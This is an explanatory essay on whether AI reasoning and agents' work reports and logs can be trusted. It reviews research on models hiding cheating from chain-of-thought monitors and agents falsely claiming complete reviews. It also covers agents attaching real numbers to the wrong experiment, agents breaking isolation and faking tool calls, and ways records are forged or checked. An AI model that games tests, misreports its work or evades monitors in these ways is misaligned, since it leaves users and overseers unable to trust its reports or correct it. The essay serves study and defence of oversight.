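Anwar and colleagues think that protecting reasoning from pressure is not enough, and that developers should train models to be monitorable. Rewarding a model whenever a monitor approves of its reasoning would invite the problem that Baker and colleagues found, so they left the monitor out. Their method has the model write several pieces of reasoning for each question and scores each one by how much it helps to predict the output that followed:

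score = (1 / length of output) × log [P(output | its own reasoning) / average P(output | each piece of reasoning)]

Suppose a program has a 40% chance of following from its own reasoning, but a 10% chance on average across all the pieces of reasoning written for that question. The ratio is 4, and the score is positive. If every piece said "Output code", the ratio would be 1 and the score zero. A model could cheat on this measure by inventing an encoding that only it could read, so the researchers added a constraint that penalises changes to which outputs follow from a given piece of reasoning.

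They tried the method on the small model that had been hiding its cheating:

| Version | Programs that cheated | Programs that worked | Cheating programs flagged | Other programs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| After, without the constraint | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| After, with the constraint | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

With the constraint, cheating programs were nearly ten times as likely to be flagged as honest ones (37.4% against 3.9%), so a flag became useful evidence of cheating. Unflagged reasoning was still weak evidence of honesty, because it was only about 1.5 times as likely with an honest program as with a cheating one (96.1% against 62.6%).

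### Honest records or better performances?

Anwar and colleagues distinguish "revelation", as when a pupil who has been copying her homework starts admitting it, from "replacement", as when she stops copying. In the coding experiment, much of the improvement was replacement. When they gave the retrained model's reasoning to the original model, it tended to write correct programs too, so the retrained model had mainly learned to follow better plans.

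Training probably also exposed some cheating that would otherwise have stayed hidden. Before training, the monitor caught about 1.2 cheating programs per 100 attempts (1.4% of 86.3), and afterwards it caught about 10 (37.4% of 26.6). If training had only removed hidden cheating, the number caught would not have risen.

The same calculation gives a different result in another of their experiments, which used a customer-support model that had learned to deny product defects and disguise its reasons. It had learned the disguise from documents about a monitor and the threat of a shutdown, without any reward for clean reasoning. After the training, its denials fell from 55.6% to 24.5% of the cases with a defect, and the share of denials the monitor caught rose from 39.5% to 93.1%. The monitor therefore caught about 22 denials per 100 such cases before the training and 23 after. The training may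 have only removed the hidden denials. Customers would benefit either way, but that would not show that the model had become more open about the denials it still made.

Longer reasoning is not necessarily more honest, either. Anwar and colleagues looked for passages that noticeably changed how likely the model was to give its final answer. On hard science questions, the training lengthened a large model's reasoning from an average of 71 sentences to as many as 115. The share of responses with at least one such passage rose only from 41.9% to 45.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. On questions of ethical judgement, another model's reasoning nearly doubled in length, but a smaller proportion of the text affected the answer. Some of the added text may therefore have been performative.

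Yan and Hewitt tried a different fix. They showed another AI model some outputs from the faulty training, along with their rewards, and asked it what seemed to be rewarded. They then added its description to the training prompts, so that the model being trained learned to write about the reward even without the description. The monitor's success at catching wrong outputs rose from 18% to 85%, and the trained model's reasoning included sentences such as "We need to produce buggy solution".

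That sounds like a confession, but another model had supplied the idea, so the model might have been reciting it. To find out whether such sentences could affect behaviour, Yan and Hewitt gave the reasoning to the original, untrained models. On the coding task, the new reasoning led to wrong outputs 28 percentage points more often than the old reasoning, so the sentences could at least direct a model's work. On the word-limit task it made almost no difference, because the old reasoning already listed so many topics that the answers came out too long. The method also caused false alarms. The monitor flagged a correctly trained judge that had learned to write about aiming for a tie regardless of quality.

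To tell whether training has made a model's reasoning more honest or only a better performance, researchers need misbehaviour that they can confirm without reading the reasoning, for instance with hidden tests. Preferably, it should be a kind that the training never covered. They could then compare the model's reasoning on attempts where it cheated with its reasoning on attempts at the same task where it didn't. If the training had made the reasoning more honest, a monitor reading it would catch more of the cheating without raising more false alarms. If the training had only improved the performance, the reasoning would become clearer and more complete in both cases, but the monitor would be no better at telling them apart. Researchers could also delete a stated plan from the reasoning to see whether the behaviour changed. Anwar and colleagues' coding experiment passes part of this test,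 but it used a model that they had made deceptive themselves. They acknowledge that the method may not work on failures that arise naturally in stronger models.

### What users see

Anthropic shows users automatic summaries of Claude's reasoning. OpenAI also chose to show summaries when it released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. It cited user experience, its competitive position and the value of keeping the raw reasoning for monitoring.

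Korbak and colleagues considered whether companies should publish their models' raw reasoning so that users could report problems. They worried that publishing it would give companies legal and reputational reasons to train the reasoning to look safe. The models would then be writing for customers, much as an audited organisation writes for its inspector. They made no recommendation.

A summary lets the company tidy what the public sees without changing the original reasoning, much as the curtained crews in Bernstein's phone factory kept two records of their output. But the summary describes reasoning that is itself an account of how the model reached its answer, and users can't compare the summary with the original to see what is missing. Someone else has to be able to make that comparison, as the UK AI Security Institute could when it tested Mythos 5 with full access to the reasoning.

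Companies may also gain from showing a process, whatever it contains. In 2011, the business researchers Ryan Buell and Michael Norton reported five experiments with simulated travel and dating websites. People sometimes preferred a site that displayed the work it was supposedly doing to one that returned identical results instantly, an effect the researchers called the "labor illusion". Scrolling reasoning may have the same appeal, even if the model settled on its answer in the first line. The experiments measured how much people valued a service, but didn't test whether they believed wrong answers.

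Google DeepMind researchers studied people who were checking the factual accuracy of AI outputs. According to Shah and Farquhar's summary, giving the checkers evidence that an AI had found helped a lot, but adding details such as the AI's reasoning and confidence could make them trust it too much, and their overall accuracy fell. The summary does not separate the effect of the reasoning from that of the stated confidence, and people using a chatbot at home may behave differently from people whose task is to find mistakes. Still, it makes sense that evidence would help more than explanations, because a checker can compare a quoted source with the claim, whereas a persuasive explanation may only repeat the model's mistake.

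## Do AI agents' reports and logs show what the agents did?

When an AI agent finishes a long task, its user often reads only its work report. Someone can check the report against the run log, which lists the files the agent opened, the commands it ran, and the results of each. An agent does not normally write its own run log, whereas KPMG's staff put together the audit files that inspectors read.

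### Checking one report

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents for a one-page brief on the security of a company's billing software, which consists of 100 files. One agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, reported that it had read "the full service source", roughly 2,300 lines in about 100 files.

To check this, the researchers identified the lines unique to each file and searched the run log for them in the text that the agent's tools had returned. They counted a file as touched if at least one of its unique lines appeared there. A file's name in a command did not count. The agent had touched 41 files and never opened the other 59, so it could not have read the full source.

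The researchers had also planted four defects, including code that stored customers' full card numbers and returned them on request. The agent reported none of the four, three of which were in files it never opened. Its description of the review would have given the company no reason to look in the other 59 files.

The test is lenient, because a text search that returns one line from a thousand-line file counts as touching that file. The comparison can therefore expose a false claim to have read a file, but a claim that passes may still be false.

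### How often agents hid the gaps

Smyth and colleagues built five such tasks, which they call OverclaimBench. Two of the others were also code reviews, of 100 and 221 files. In the remaining two, agents had to check 240 mathematical proofs or plan a software team's next round of work from 519 documents. Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three code reviews. This left 1,140 runs. All the files for any one task fit in the context window of each of the eight proprietary models, so those models did not skip files for lack of room.

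In 774 runs (67.9%), the agent left at least one file untouched. This can be reasonable, since a reviewer may search for particular problems instead of reading everything. But the prompts asked agents to explain how they had scoped the review, so an agent that skipped files had an obvious place to mention it.

| What the agent did | Runs | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
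| Touched every file | 366 | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Left files untouched and admitted it | 152 | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Left files untouched and did not mention it | 213 | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Left files untouched and claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% | 58.2% |

Smyth and colleagues call the last two kinds of run misleading. These made up 80.4% of incomplete runs, with the agent claiming a complete review in 52.8% and not mentioning the gap in 27.5%.

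A report that mentions no gap is therefore weak evidence of a complete review. If agents that touched every file never reported a gap, a report that mentioned none was only about 1.2 times as likely after a complete review as after an incomplete one (1 / 0.804), and only 37% of the 988 such reports followed a complete review.

Every model gave a misleading report in more than half of its incomplete runs, from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna, but the reports misled in different ways. Grok-4.6 claimed a complete review in only 10% of its incomplete runs and didn't mention the gap in 66%. Claude Opus 5 always either disclosed the gap or claimed there was none.

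Some of the claims were plainly false. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 opened one proof out of 240 and reported that it had read them all in full. Others were literally true but misleading. GPT-5.6-terra reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but compiling a file doesn't show its contents to the agent, and it never opened 85 of the modules. In a more honest run, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, and called the 113 unread ones in one folder "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

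Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file. The paper's discussion gives this as 1.8 times the risk of missing at least one defect, but the published counts are of defects, not runs. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects when they had seen all the relevant lines and 1.8% when they had not, so unread files probably explain much of the difference in miss rates.

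The comparison also pools tasks of unequal difficulty, which can distort it. Agents that reported a gap in their review missed the most defects, partly because many of them were checking proofs, where errors were harder to spot. Their users at least knew the review was incomplete.

Many agents can hand parts of a task to helper agents. In a further 1,200 runs with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues required helpers in half and forbade them in the other half. Agents reported 69.6% of the planted defects with helpers and 49.9% without, and there were 195 incomplete reviews with helpers, compared with 342 without. But more of the incomplete reviews were misleading when agents used helpers (93.8%, compared with 80.7%). Perhaps the main agent often lacked information about the remaining gaps because its helpers had done the reading. Users were still better off with helpers, since about 30%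 of all those runs produced misleading reports, compared with 46% of runs without helpers.

These rates apply to demanding tasks. The researchers designed the sets of files to make a thorough review hard, because simpler ones did not reliably produce overclaiming. They also tested only five tasks. Another AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, judged whether each incomplete report admitted the gap, left it out or denied it. When it judged every incomplete run eight times, it gave the same verdict all eight times for 91.1% of them. That shows the judge is consistent, but not that people would agree with it. Most of the inconsistency was between "left out" and "denied", so the combined figure of 80.4% is more reliable than the two figures that make it up. The count of untouched files doesn't depend on the judge.

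### Reports from real coding sessions

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied reports that agents wrote for software developers during ordinary work. The developers had chosen to publish their session logs. The researchers took one report from each of a random sample of sessions and checked the claims in 435 reports against the log up to the point where each report was written. They found that 162 reports (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and that 100 of those contained more than one.

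They counted a claim as unfaithful if it contradicted the log or went beyond what the log could support. One agent tested a plug-in by itself with a simulated client, then assured the user that it would start normally in the real program. The plug-in hung instead, but the claim would have been unfaithful even if it had started.

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found a lower rate, but it counted only claims of completion that the records contradicted and left out those that were merely unsupported, so the studies don't necessarily disagree. Coding agents were asked to build or improve other agents, and contradicted claims appeared in 6 of 42 final reports (14%) on building an agent from scratch and 3 of 19 (16%) on improving one. None of the reports that admitted partial failure turned out to be false, which suggests that an agent's admission of failure deserves more trust than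 its claim of success.

Yang and colleagues classified agents' errors using a separate set of 339 claims that agents had retracted or corrected after users challenged them. Agents overstated their success in 69.3% of these claims, misreported what they had observed in 13.3%, gave faulty technical explanations in 12.4% and attached evidence to the wrong thing in 8.3%. Users are more likely to notice a program that still crashes than a miscounted to-do list, so the proportions among all unfaithful claims may differ.

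The agents that overstated their results had often done real work. One agent combined two sets of changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the changes to the wrong copy of the project, so the user still didn't have them where they were needed. Another agent reported that a new version of a service was "deployed and healthy" based on a health check of the old version. Anyone who checked only for passing tests or a healthy service would have accepted both reports.

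Users needed a median of three more messages to sort out a challenged claim. Claims that nobody challenged could have caused more trouble. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 73 experienced users, who considered agents' more severe failures harder to notice.

Yang and colleagues also built a program, FaithDetector, that uses the model GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the log. It scored 93.06% on macro-F1, a measure that counts both misses and false alarms and weights faithful and unfaithful claims equally. The same model scored 80.42% when the researchers gave it the log and just asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

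FaithDetector caught 87% of the unfaithful claims and wrongly flagged about 2% of the faithful ones. Unfaithful claims were about 39 times as likely to be flagged as faithful ones (0.870 / 0.0224). The absence of a flag was weaker evidence, about 7.5 times as likely for a faithful claim as for an unfaithful one (0.978 / 0.130). Some false alarms occurred because the detector required too much proof. For example, it flagged a claim that an installation command had created a file because the agent had not checked for the file, even though the command normally creates it. The scores may be slightly too high, since the researchers' own annotations were used as the correct answers and could contain the same mistakes as the detector's results.

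### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

Among the challenged coding claims, the least common problem was evidence attached to the wrong thing. This may be the main problem, however, with numbers in papers that agents write about their own experiments. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examined 135 papers by nine agents, each of which had worked on 15 open research problems. An AI judge had passed only 21 of the papers on research integrity. Commentators tend to call such failures fabrication, which suggests the agents made up their results.

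The researchers took 256 numbers from 18 of the papers and looked for their sources in the agents' files. They set aside 45 that were not results and traced 158 to the right source. Of the 53 they could not support, 47 were misattributed, meaning they were real values from the wrong experiment, measure or run. The other 6 had no source in the files. The sample deliberately included extra numbers that had passed an automated check. After correcting for this, the researchers estimated that 81% of unsupported numbers were misattributed.

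One paper reported a score of 0.9992 for its new method, but the score came from a run of the competing method. Another reported a multiplier of 1.57, but the matching entry was a timer reading of 1.57 seconds. The six numbers with no source weren't necessarily invented. Some came from earlier research, and agents may have calculated others while writing and never saved them.

The obvious automatic check is to search the agent's files for each number. This search found all 158 traceable numbers, but it also found 50 of the 53 unsupported ones. A traceable number is therefore only 1.06 times as likely to be found as an unsupported one (a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.94).

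Alfaqeeh and colleagues' program also compares the words around a number with the label on the matching result, then tests whether slightly different numbers would have matched just as well. It certified 85 numbers, of which 78 were traceable. It failed to certify another 80 that people could trace, so a missing certificate is a reason to look further, not evidence of misconduct.

A misattributed number may be an innocent copying mistake, but an agent that borrowed a rival method's score to make its own results look better would leave the same mismatch. The files can show which run produced the number, but not how it ended up in the wrong sentence. Two members of the research team assigned the labels, and all the papers came from one benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), so the proportions of misattributed and missing numbers could differ elsewhere.

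### Why agents overclaim

Smyth and colleagues define an overclaim as a mismatch between an agent's report and the evidence the agent already had, so an overclaim need not be a deliberate lie. Their results would be the same whatever caused the mismatch.

One common explanation is that training rewards agents for appearing to have finished the work. If a grader sees only the report, an agent that falsely claims to have read 240 proofs can score as well as one that read them, with far less work. An agent that admits it left 113 unread might score worse.

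Some evidence suggests that rewards can lead models to overclaim. Smyth and colleagues cite OpenAI's explanation that its o3 model made false claims about its own actions because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. Yang and colleagues cite Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to predict how an agent's environment would respond. It learned to add assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from an AI judge without making the predictions more accurate. But neither team tested whether such rewards caused the overclaims it had found. A proper test would train the same agent with and without the suspect reward and compare the reports.

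The graders might not have been fooled. If the training tasks were so easy that agents always did the work they reported, finishing a job and reporting it finished would have earned the same rewards, so training could not have taught agents which one mattered. The difference would appear only on a job long enough to give agents a reason to skip it.

OpenAI tried to correct the o3 problem by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure, according to Smyth and colleagues. Its later GPT-5.6 models still misled in 93.6% of their incomplete runs on OverclaimBench. What they learned from impossible tasks may not have carried over to long, tedious ones. But it's unclear whether the training helped at all, because there was no version of GPT-5.6 without it to compare against. In the experiment with helpers, the more capable models in each family were about as likely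 as the others to mislead when their reviews were incomplete.

Some overclaims may not be attempts to look good. Smyth and colleagues gave a model one faulty proof to check. In the runs where it approved the proof, it restated the faulty step in the correct, familiar form without mentioning the change, and reported that it had checked the argument line by line. The model may have recognised a standard proof instead of reading the one it was given. An agent can also pass on a helper's false claim without checking it, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 sometimes does this.

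### The case for reading logs

People who test agents usually record only whether each task succeeded. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (May 2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues argued that such scores can't be trusted unless somebody also studies the logs. An agent may pass because it found the answer on a website, or fail because it lacked a tool. It may also do something dangerous on the way to a correct result.

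Their main example is τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark in which agents handle requests from simulated airline customers. Kirgis and colleagues studied logs from 13 models and found that 25 of the 50 tasks were flawed. In some, the official answer contradicted the airline policy that the agent had to follow. On average, agents reliably completed 20.8% of all the tasks, meaning they succeeded in all five attempts. When the researchers removed the flawed tasks, the figure rose to 40.0%, which implies that agents reliably completed only about 1.6% of the flawed ones. The researchers had looked for flaws partly among tasks that nearly every agent failed, so removing the flawed tasks was bound to raise the scores, but they also checked each one by hand.

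The logs also showed differences that didn't appear in the scores. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about the same, but customers were roughly four times as likely to talk GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the airline's policy, for example by giving an improper refund.

Kirgis and colleagues argued that designing better tests can't replace reading logs, because nobody can foresee every shortcut an agent will find. Critics could object that people can't read thousands of long logs, so they will use AI judges, which also have to be checked. Kirgis and colleagues replied that spotting one kind of behaviour in a log is much easier than carrying out the task, and that people can check a sample of the judge's decisions. The objection is weaker still when a simple program can do the checking, as with the untouched files in OverclaimBench. Kirgis and colleagues did not claim that logs are enough by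 themselves.

### What a log can miss

A run log records what an agent did but not why. It can show that an agent left 59 files unopened, but not whether the agent forgot them or judged them unimportant. Kirgis and colleagues recommend logs that also include the model's visible reasoning, but this reasoning is the model's own account and may leave out what determined its actions.

An agent can also open a file without examining it. Among the OverclaimBench runs that accessed every file, 17.8% retrieved less than half of the lines. In one run that accessed every file, GPT-5.6-sol reported that it had read all 240 proofs, but its tools had returned only 57% of the text. Even if every line had appeared in the log, the model might not have checked the argument, as the faulty proof showed. Other claims concern events outside the log. Yang and colleagues left 56 of 395 challenged claims unclassified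 because the records did not establish the state of the work.

A log can also understate what an agent did if it leaves out the work of helper agents. Some products store each helper's activity separately, so Smyth and colleagues had to collect those records and add them to the main log. In one run, Claude Fable 5 used seven helpers to read all 519 planning documents and accurately reported this. Without the helpers' records, its report would have looked like an overclaim. But the combined log counts a file as touched even if the main agent saw only a helper's summary of it.

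Logs are stronger evidence when the agent cannot write to them. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent reporting that a planted file had never run, although independent logs that the agent could not write to had recorded the file running 19 times.

Smyth and colleagues also describe how agents that were supposed to be isolated hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a test. The agents expected the scorer to inspect their logs, and they tried out ways to tamper with them. The evaluation organisation METR investigated and found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts.

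An agent could also run commands just to make its log look thorough, without altering the log. A single command can print one line from every file in a folder, which counts as touching them all under OverclaimBench's definition. The agents in the experiment had no particular reason to do this, because nobody had told them how the researchers would count touched files. A developer who rewarded agents for touching every file would give them a reason.

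## Which records of work are hard to stage?

An agent that can't edit its run log can still fill it with pointless commands. Cryptography is very good at exposing later changes to a record, but it does almost nothing about entries that were misleading from the start.

### Hash chains

A hash function turns any file into a number of limited length, called its hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same one. Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to time-stamp a digital document*, proposed using hashes to date documents. In a hash chain, each new hash depends on everything before it:

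h(i) = H(h(i−1), r(i))

Here r(i) is the new entry, h(i−1) is the hash after the previous entry, and H is the hash function. For example, a laboratory might log the readings 41, 58 and 36, using a toy hash function that multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the new reading and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97. The chain starts from 0, so the first hash is 41. For the second, 7 × 41 + 58 = 345, which leaves a remainder of 54.

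| Entry | Reading | Hash | Hash if somebody changes the first reading to 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 41 | 48 |
| 2 | 58 | 54 | 6 |
| 3 | 36 | 26 | 78 |

Changing the first reading changes every hash after it, so anyone who noted down the final 26 will notice. The toy function is easy to cheat, because also changing the second reading to 9 brings the final hash back to 26. Nobody knows a practical way to find such a second change with a real hash function.

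Whoever keeps the log can still alter an entry and recalculate the whole chain, so the latest hash has to be kept somewhere they can't change it. The company Surety has run a chain since 1995 and has published its current hash in *The New York Times*, according to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020). Anyone who wanted to backdate a document in that chain would have to alter old newspapers in libraries. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that if a company keeps both the log and the hashes, readers still have to trust the company.

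In *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management*, Haber and Stornetta explain that a timestamp certificate lets anyone verify that a document existed in exactly its current form at the stated time. KPMG's staff could not have obtained a certificate dated to the audit for minutes they wrote months later, but they could have obtained one for false minutes written during the audit.

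An illustrator could timestamp her working files every evening without showing them to anyone, because timestamping requires only a hash of each file, which doesn't reveal the picture. Like an early sketch sent to a client, these files would predate any accusation. But she could also timestamp several versions of events and later show only the one that suited her. A reader can prevent this by insisting on seeing every entry in the chain.

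In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a valid hash chain is any evidence that a log is true. They added a hash chain to a coding agent's log, then made the software around the agent write a false log. In 14 runs the software left out the AI model's reply, and in another 14 it invented a sentence the model had never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs. It would also have verified on an honest log, so as evidence of truth it had a likelihood ratio of 1.

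### Signed photographs

Content Credentials apply hashing to pictures and videos. A camera or editing program records how it made the file, hashes both the file and this history, and adds a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which publishes the standard, explains that any later change, even an accidental one, breaks the link between the file and its credentials.

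The value of a signature depends on who can get a trusted key. According to Kaptur's *Content provenance grows up*, signers could once join an interim list by doing little more than emailing in a certificate. C2PA planned to freeze that list on 1 January 2026, and Kaptur reports that only products that have passed a conformance programme can now produce trusted signatures. The standard is also spreading. In July 2026, C2PA announced that TikTok had joined its steering committee.

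A valid credential shows which product signed a file and that nobody has altered it since. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* notes that C2PA is not meant to determine directly whether content is trustworthy.

In September 2026, Apple (2026) announced a different approach, Reference Image, an opt-in camera mode on the iPhone 18 Pro. Apple's engineers argued that other systems sign a picture only after the device's software has processed it, so someone who had compromised the software could alter the picture first. In the new mode, the camera sensor itself signs the raw pixels. The phone also collects a timestamp about every 15 minutes and another after the photo, so the photographer must have taken it between the last two. Apple can revoke fraudulent images later. At launch, people could not take these photos in China or the EU.

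Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, called the feature the most reliable way yet of ensuring that a photo shows reality. He has worked on similar tools at the human rights organisation WITNESS, and Apple briefed him before the launch. Succinct, which makes signing software for camera apps, warns that someone can photograph an AI-generated image on a screen. The signature would be valid because the camera did capture what was in front of it. Gregory noted that Apple did not specify in its technical paper whether its fraud checks look for photographs of a screen.

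A painter could photograph her canvas in this mode every evening for three weeks. The photos would be strong evidence of when the paint went on, but not of who designed the picture. A genuine video of her painting it would have the same limitation.

Signing can also expose people who need to stay anonymous. Masnick retells WITNESS's example of a documentary maker who wants to leak footage of corporate wrongdoing. Her distributors require C2PA-enabled software, which asked for her name, email address and country when she installed it.

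### Repeating part of a model's training

Someone who steals an AI model can claim to have trained it, and inspecting the finished model may not disprove this. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposes a record of the training that would take a thief a lot of computation to fake.

Training usually starts from random parameters and adjusts them in many small steps, each using a batch of data. The trainer regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of all the parameters at that moment, and notes which data came next. A verifier can load a checkpoint, repeat the next k steps with the same data, and compare the result with the trainer's next checkpoint. That part of the record passes if

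d(W(t+k), W′(t+k)) < δ

W(t+k) stands for the trainer's parameters after step t+k, W′(t+k) for the verifier's, d for the distance between them, and δ for the largest distance the verifier will accept. The verifier has to accept some difference because the same training steps can give slightly different results on different hardware.

Repeating the whole training would take a lot of computing, so Jia and colleagues suggested checking only some of the steps. They expected a forgery to contain unusually large parameter changes, so the verifier would check the largest ones first. They calculated that a thief who had only the final parameters would need at least as much computing to reconstruct the earlier steps by working backwards as to train the model honestly.

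Instead of finding the original path, a thief can try an attack by Zhang and colleagues that invents checkpoints so close together that the differences fall within the verifier's tolerance. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) found that this attack worked only with loose settings, such as allowing a 10% difference after 100 steps. A verifier could stop it by requiring more frequent checkpoints.

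Fang and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the original proposal, then designed attacks that worked under a range of settings and took far less computation than the earlier ones. One weakness was that nobody had a precise model of how much honest runs differ, so a verifier could not set a tight tolerance without risking rejecting honest trainers. The rule of checking the largest changes also let a forger influence which steps the verifier checked. They concluded that nobody could prove such a scheme secure without understanding more about how training works.

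A forged record could also hide what a model was trained on. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) explains that two accepted records could show different data producing the same model. The records would then conflict on whether the model was trained on certain examples.

Fang and colleagues thought it would help to make trainers commit to parts of the record earlier. *SciCheck* (2026) combines the hashes of all the checkpoints from one pass through the data into a single hash, which the trainer publishes. A random draw then picks the segments to check, using a number that didn't exist when the trainer published the hash, such as the hash of the next block in a blockchain. The trainer therefore can't prepare only those segments. After the draw, the trainer keeps the chosen segments and can delete the rest to save storage.

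If a trainer faked 10% of the segments and every faked segment would fail when checked, 20 random checks would miss all the fakes about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰), and 50 checks would miss them all about 0.5% of the time. This calculation doesn't apply to fakes that would pass the comparison, such as Zhang and colleagues' tiny steps. *SciCheck* tries to catch them by comparing the error with the distance the parameters moved during the segment, so a step no longer passes just because it is tiny.

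### Doing the work again

Investigators can check a result by repeating the work, whatever the state of the original record. A successful repeat is evidence that the result is right, but not that the first person did the work. If an audit team reported a calculation it never did and happened to give the correct figure, someone who did the calculation would get the same figure. A failed repeat doesn't prove that the work was faked, since the first person may have made an honest mistake or the second may have done something differently.

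Repeating all the work roughly doubles its cost. Random checks are cheaper, as in Gujarat, where engineers remeasured only some of the factories. Some work can't be repeated. An exam candidate who sits the same paper twice has already seen the questions, and a factory may be burning different fuel by the time an inspector comes back.

### Asking for something unexpected

Answers to unexpected questions are harder to stage than a record that someone can prepare for weeks. In an oral exam, a lecturer might ask a student how her essay's conclusion would change if one of her sources were wrong. Viewers can similarly ask an artist on a livestream to turn a figure's head or move the light to the other side.

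Suppose an essay's author can answer 90% of such questions and someone who copied it can answer 60%. If the answers are independent, the author has a 66% chance of answering four questions correctly (0.9⁴) and the copyist has a 13% chance (0.6⁴). The author is about five times as likely as the copyist to answer all four correctly, so four correct answers have a likelihood ratio of about 5. If the questions leak and the copyist learns the answers, both may do equally well, and the ratio falls to 1.

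A bad answer is weaker evidence. In this example, the honest author gets at least one question wrong 34% of the time and the copyist 87% of the time, a ratio of only about 2.5. Honest students who are nervous or speaking a second language might get one wrong more often than 34% of the time. The lecturer could first ask about an unrelated topic the student certainly knows, to see how well the student explains it.

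Ten-minute oral exams for 1,000 students would take about 167 hours, so a university might reserve them for important essays or choose students at random. A student who knows the course well could answer questions about an essay that an AI wrote, but the exam would still show that she understands the subject.

### Traces held by somebody else

Auditors often confirm a company's balance directly with its bank, because the bank keeps its own records and has little reason to help the company mislead them. Other parties also hold records of what AI agents do, such as a mail server's log of the emails it delivers for them.

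A run log is independent of the agent if the agent can't write to it, but it may not be independent of the company running the agent. The company can still use the log to check on its own agent, but a customer who doubts the company has to treat the log as the company's own account. Dai and colleagues examined 16 frameworks for running agents and found that none kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

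*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives an invented example of a firm that claims a person approves every email its agent sends outside the firm. The agent's log is signed, and its hash chain verifies. But the log lists three emails with attachments, while the mail server recorded four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth without logging it, or a person may have used the account. Without the mail server's record, nobody would know about the fourth email.

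Zhao proves that if the agent could have sent an unapproved email without changing any independent record, no check of those records can confirm that every email had approval. A single email missing from a complete list of approvals would disprove the claim. An approval record still can't show whether the person understood the email before approving it.

The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically, from December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others. Zhao points out that the Act doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim.

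Some proposals would make other parties' records easier to collect. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) describes a design in which a service that receives a request from an agent signs a receipt, encrypts it for the agent's owner and publishes it in a public log. The owner can then compare the receipts with what the agent reported.

### How well does a second record work?

Dai and colleagues tested a second record on coding agents. They placed a separate program between the agent's software and the AI model to copy every message between them. The program also logged every process that started and every file that changed on the computer. The agent's software could not write to this second record or reach the model by another route. The researchers then looked for anything that appeared in only one of the two records.

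In the strictest test, the comparison rules were written before the agents ran. Then 66 of the resulting records were altered by adding, removing or changing one item in each, and the comparison caught 64 of them. It raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records, though it found real gaps in some. SWE-agent, a widely used program, had left out tool calls that the model made, without any tampering.

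An accurate record was therefore about 33 times as likely as an altered one to pass without a flag (1 / 0.03). People and AI models who read only the agent's record did much worse. In a test on other records, the AI reader with the fewest false alarms flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals, so an original was only about 1.9 times as likely as an altered record to pass (0.95 / 0.51). Human readers, judged by the majority view of three per record, caught 37% of the alterations and wrongly suspected 10% of the originals.

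The comparison rules needed careful work. In an earlier test, they caught 109 of 115 alterations, but they also flagged 37 of the 115 originals when the researchers used only the exceptions they had named beforehand. Most of these false alarms came from the last output of a run, which the software never sends back to the model. After the researchers added more exceptions, the comparison flagged only one original.

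The second log required fairly little storage and code. It took up 1.08 times the storage of the records it checked, or 2.78 times in the form the researchers actually stored. The comparison took about 230 lines of standard code, not counting the rules for each record format.

Each side of the log also revealed falsifications that the other missed. In 14 runs, Dai and colleagues set the software to report any failing test as passed, both to the model and in the record, so the messages to the model matched the false record. But the log of processes still showed the failure in all 11 runs where a test had failed.

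A company that controlled both logs could alter both. For one set of runs, the model's provider had kept its own copies of all 708 requests and replies, which matched the second log exactly. Such checks are possible only if the provider keeps copies and is willing to share them. The tasks in these tests lasted at most seven minutes, and the tests measured whether the records were accurate, not whether the agents had done good work.

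### Does every safeguard become a new target?

People who know how a safeguard works can plan around it. Dai and colleagues tested this by giving an AI model their comparison rules, the exceptions to them and the second log, then asking it to add a false item to each of 50 records. The comparison caught every newly written sentence. But in 35 cases the model repeated a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record. These all passed because the rules checked only whether the sentence had ever appeared.

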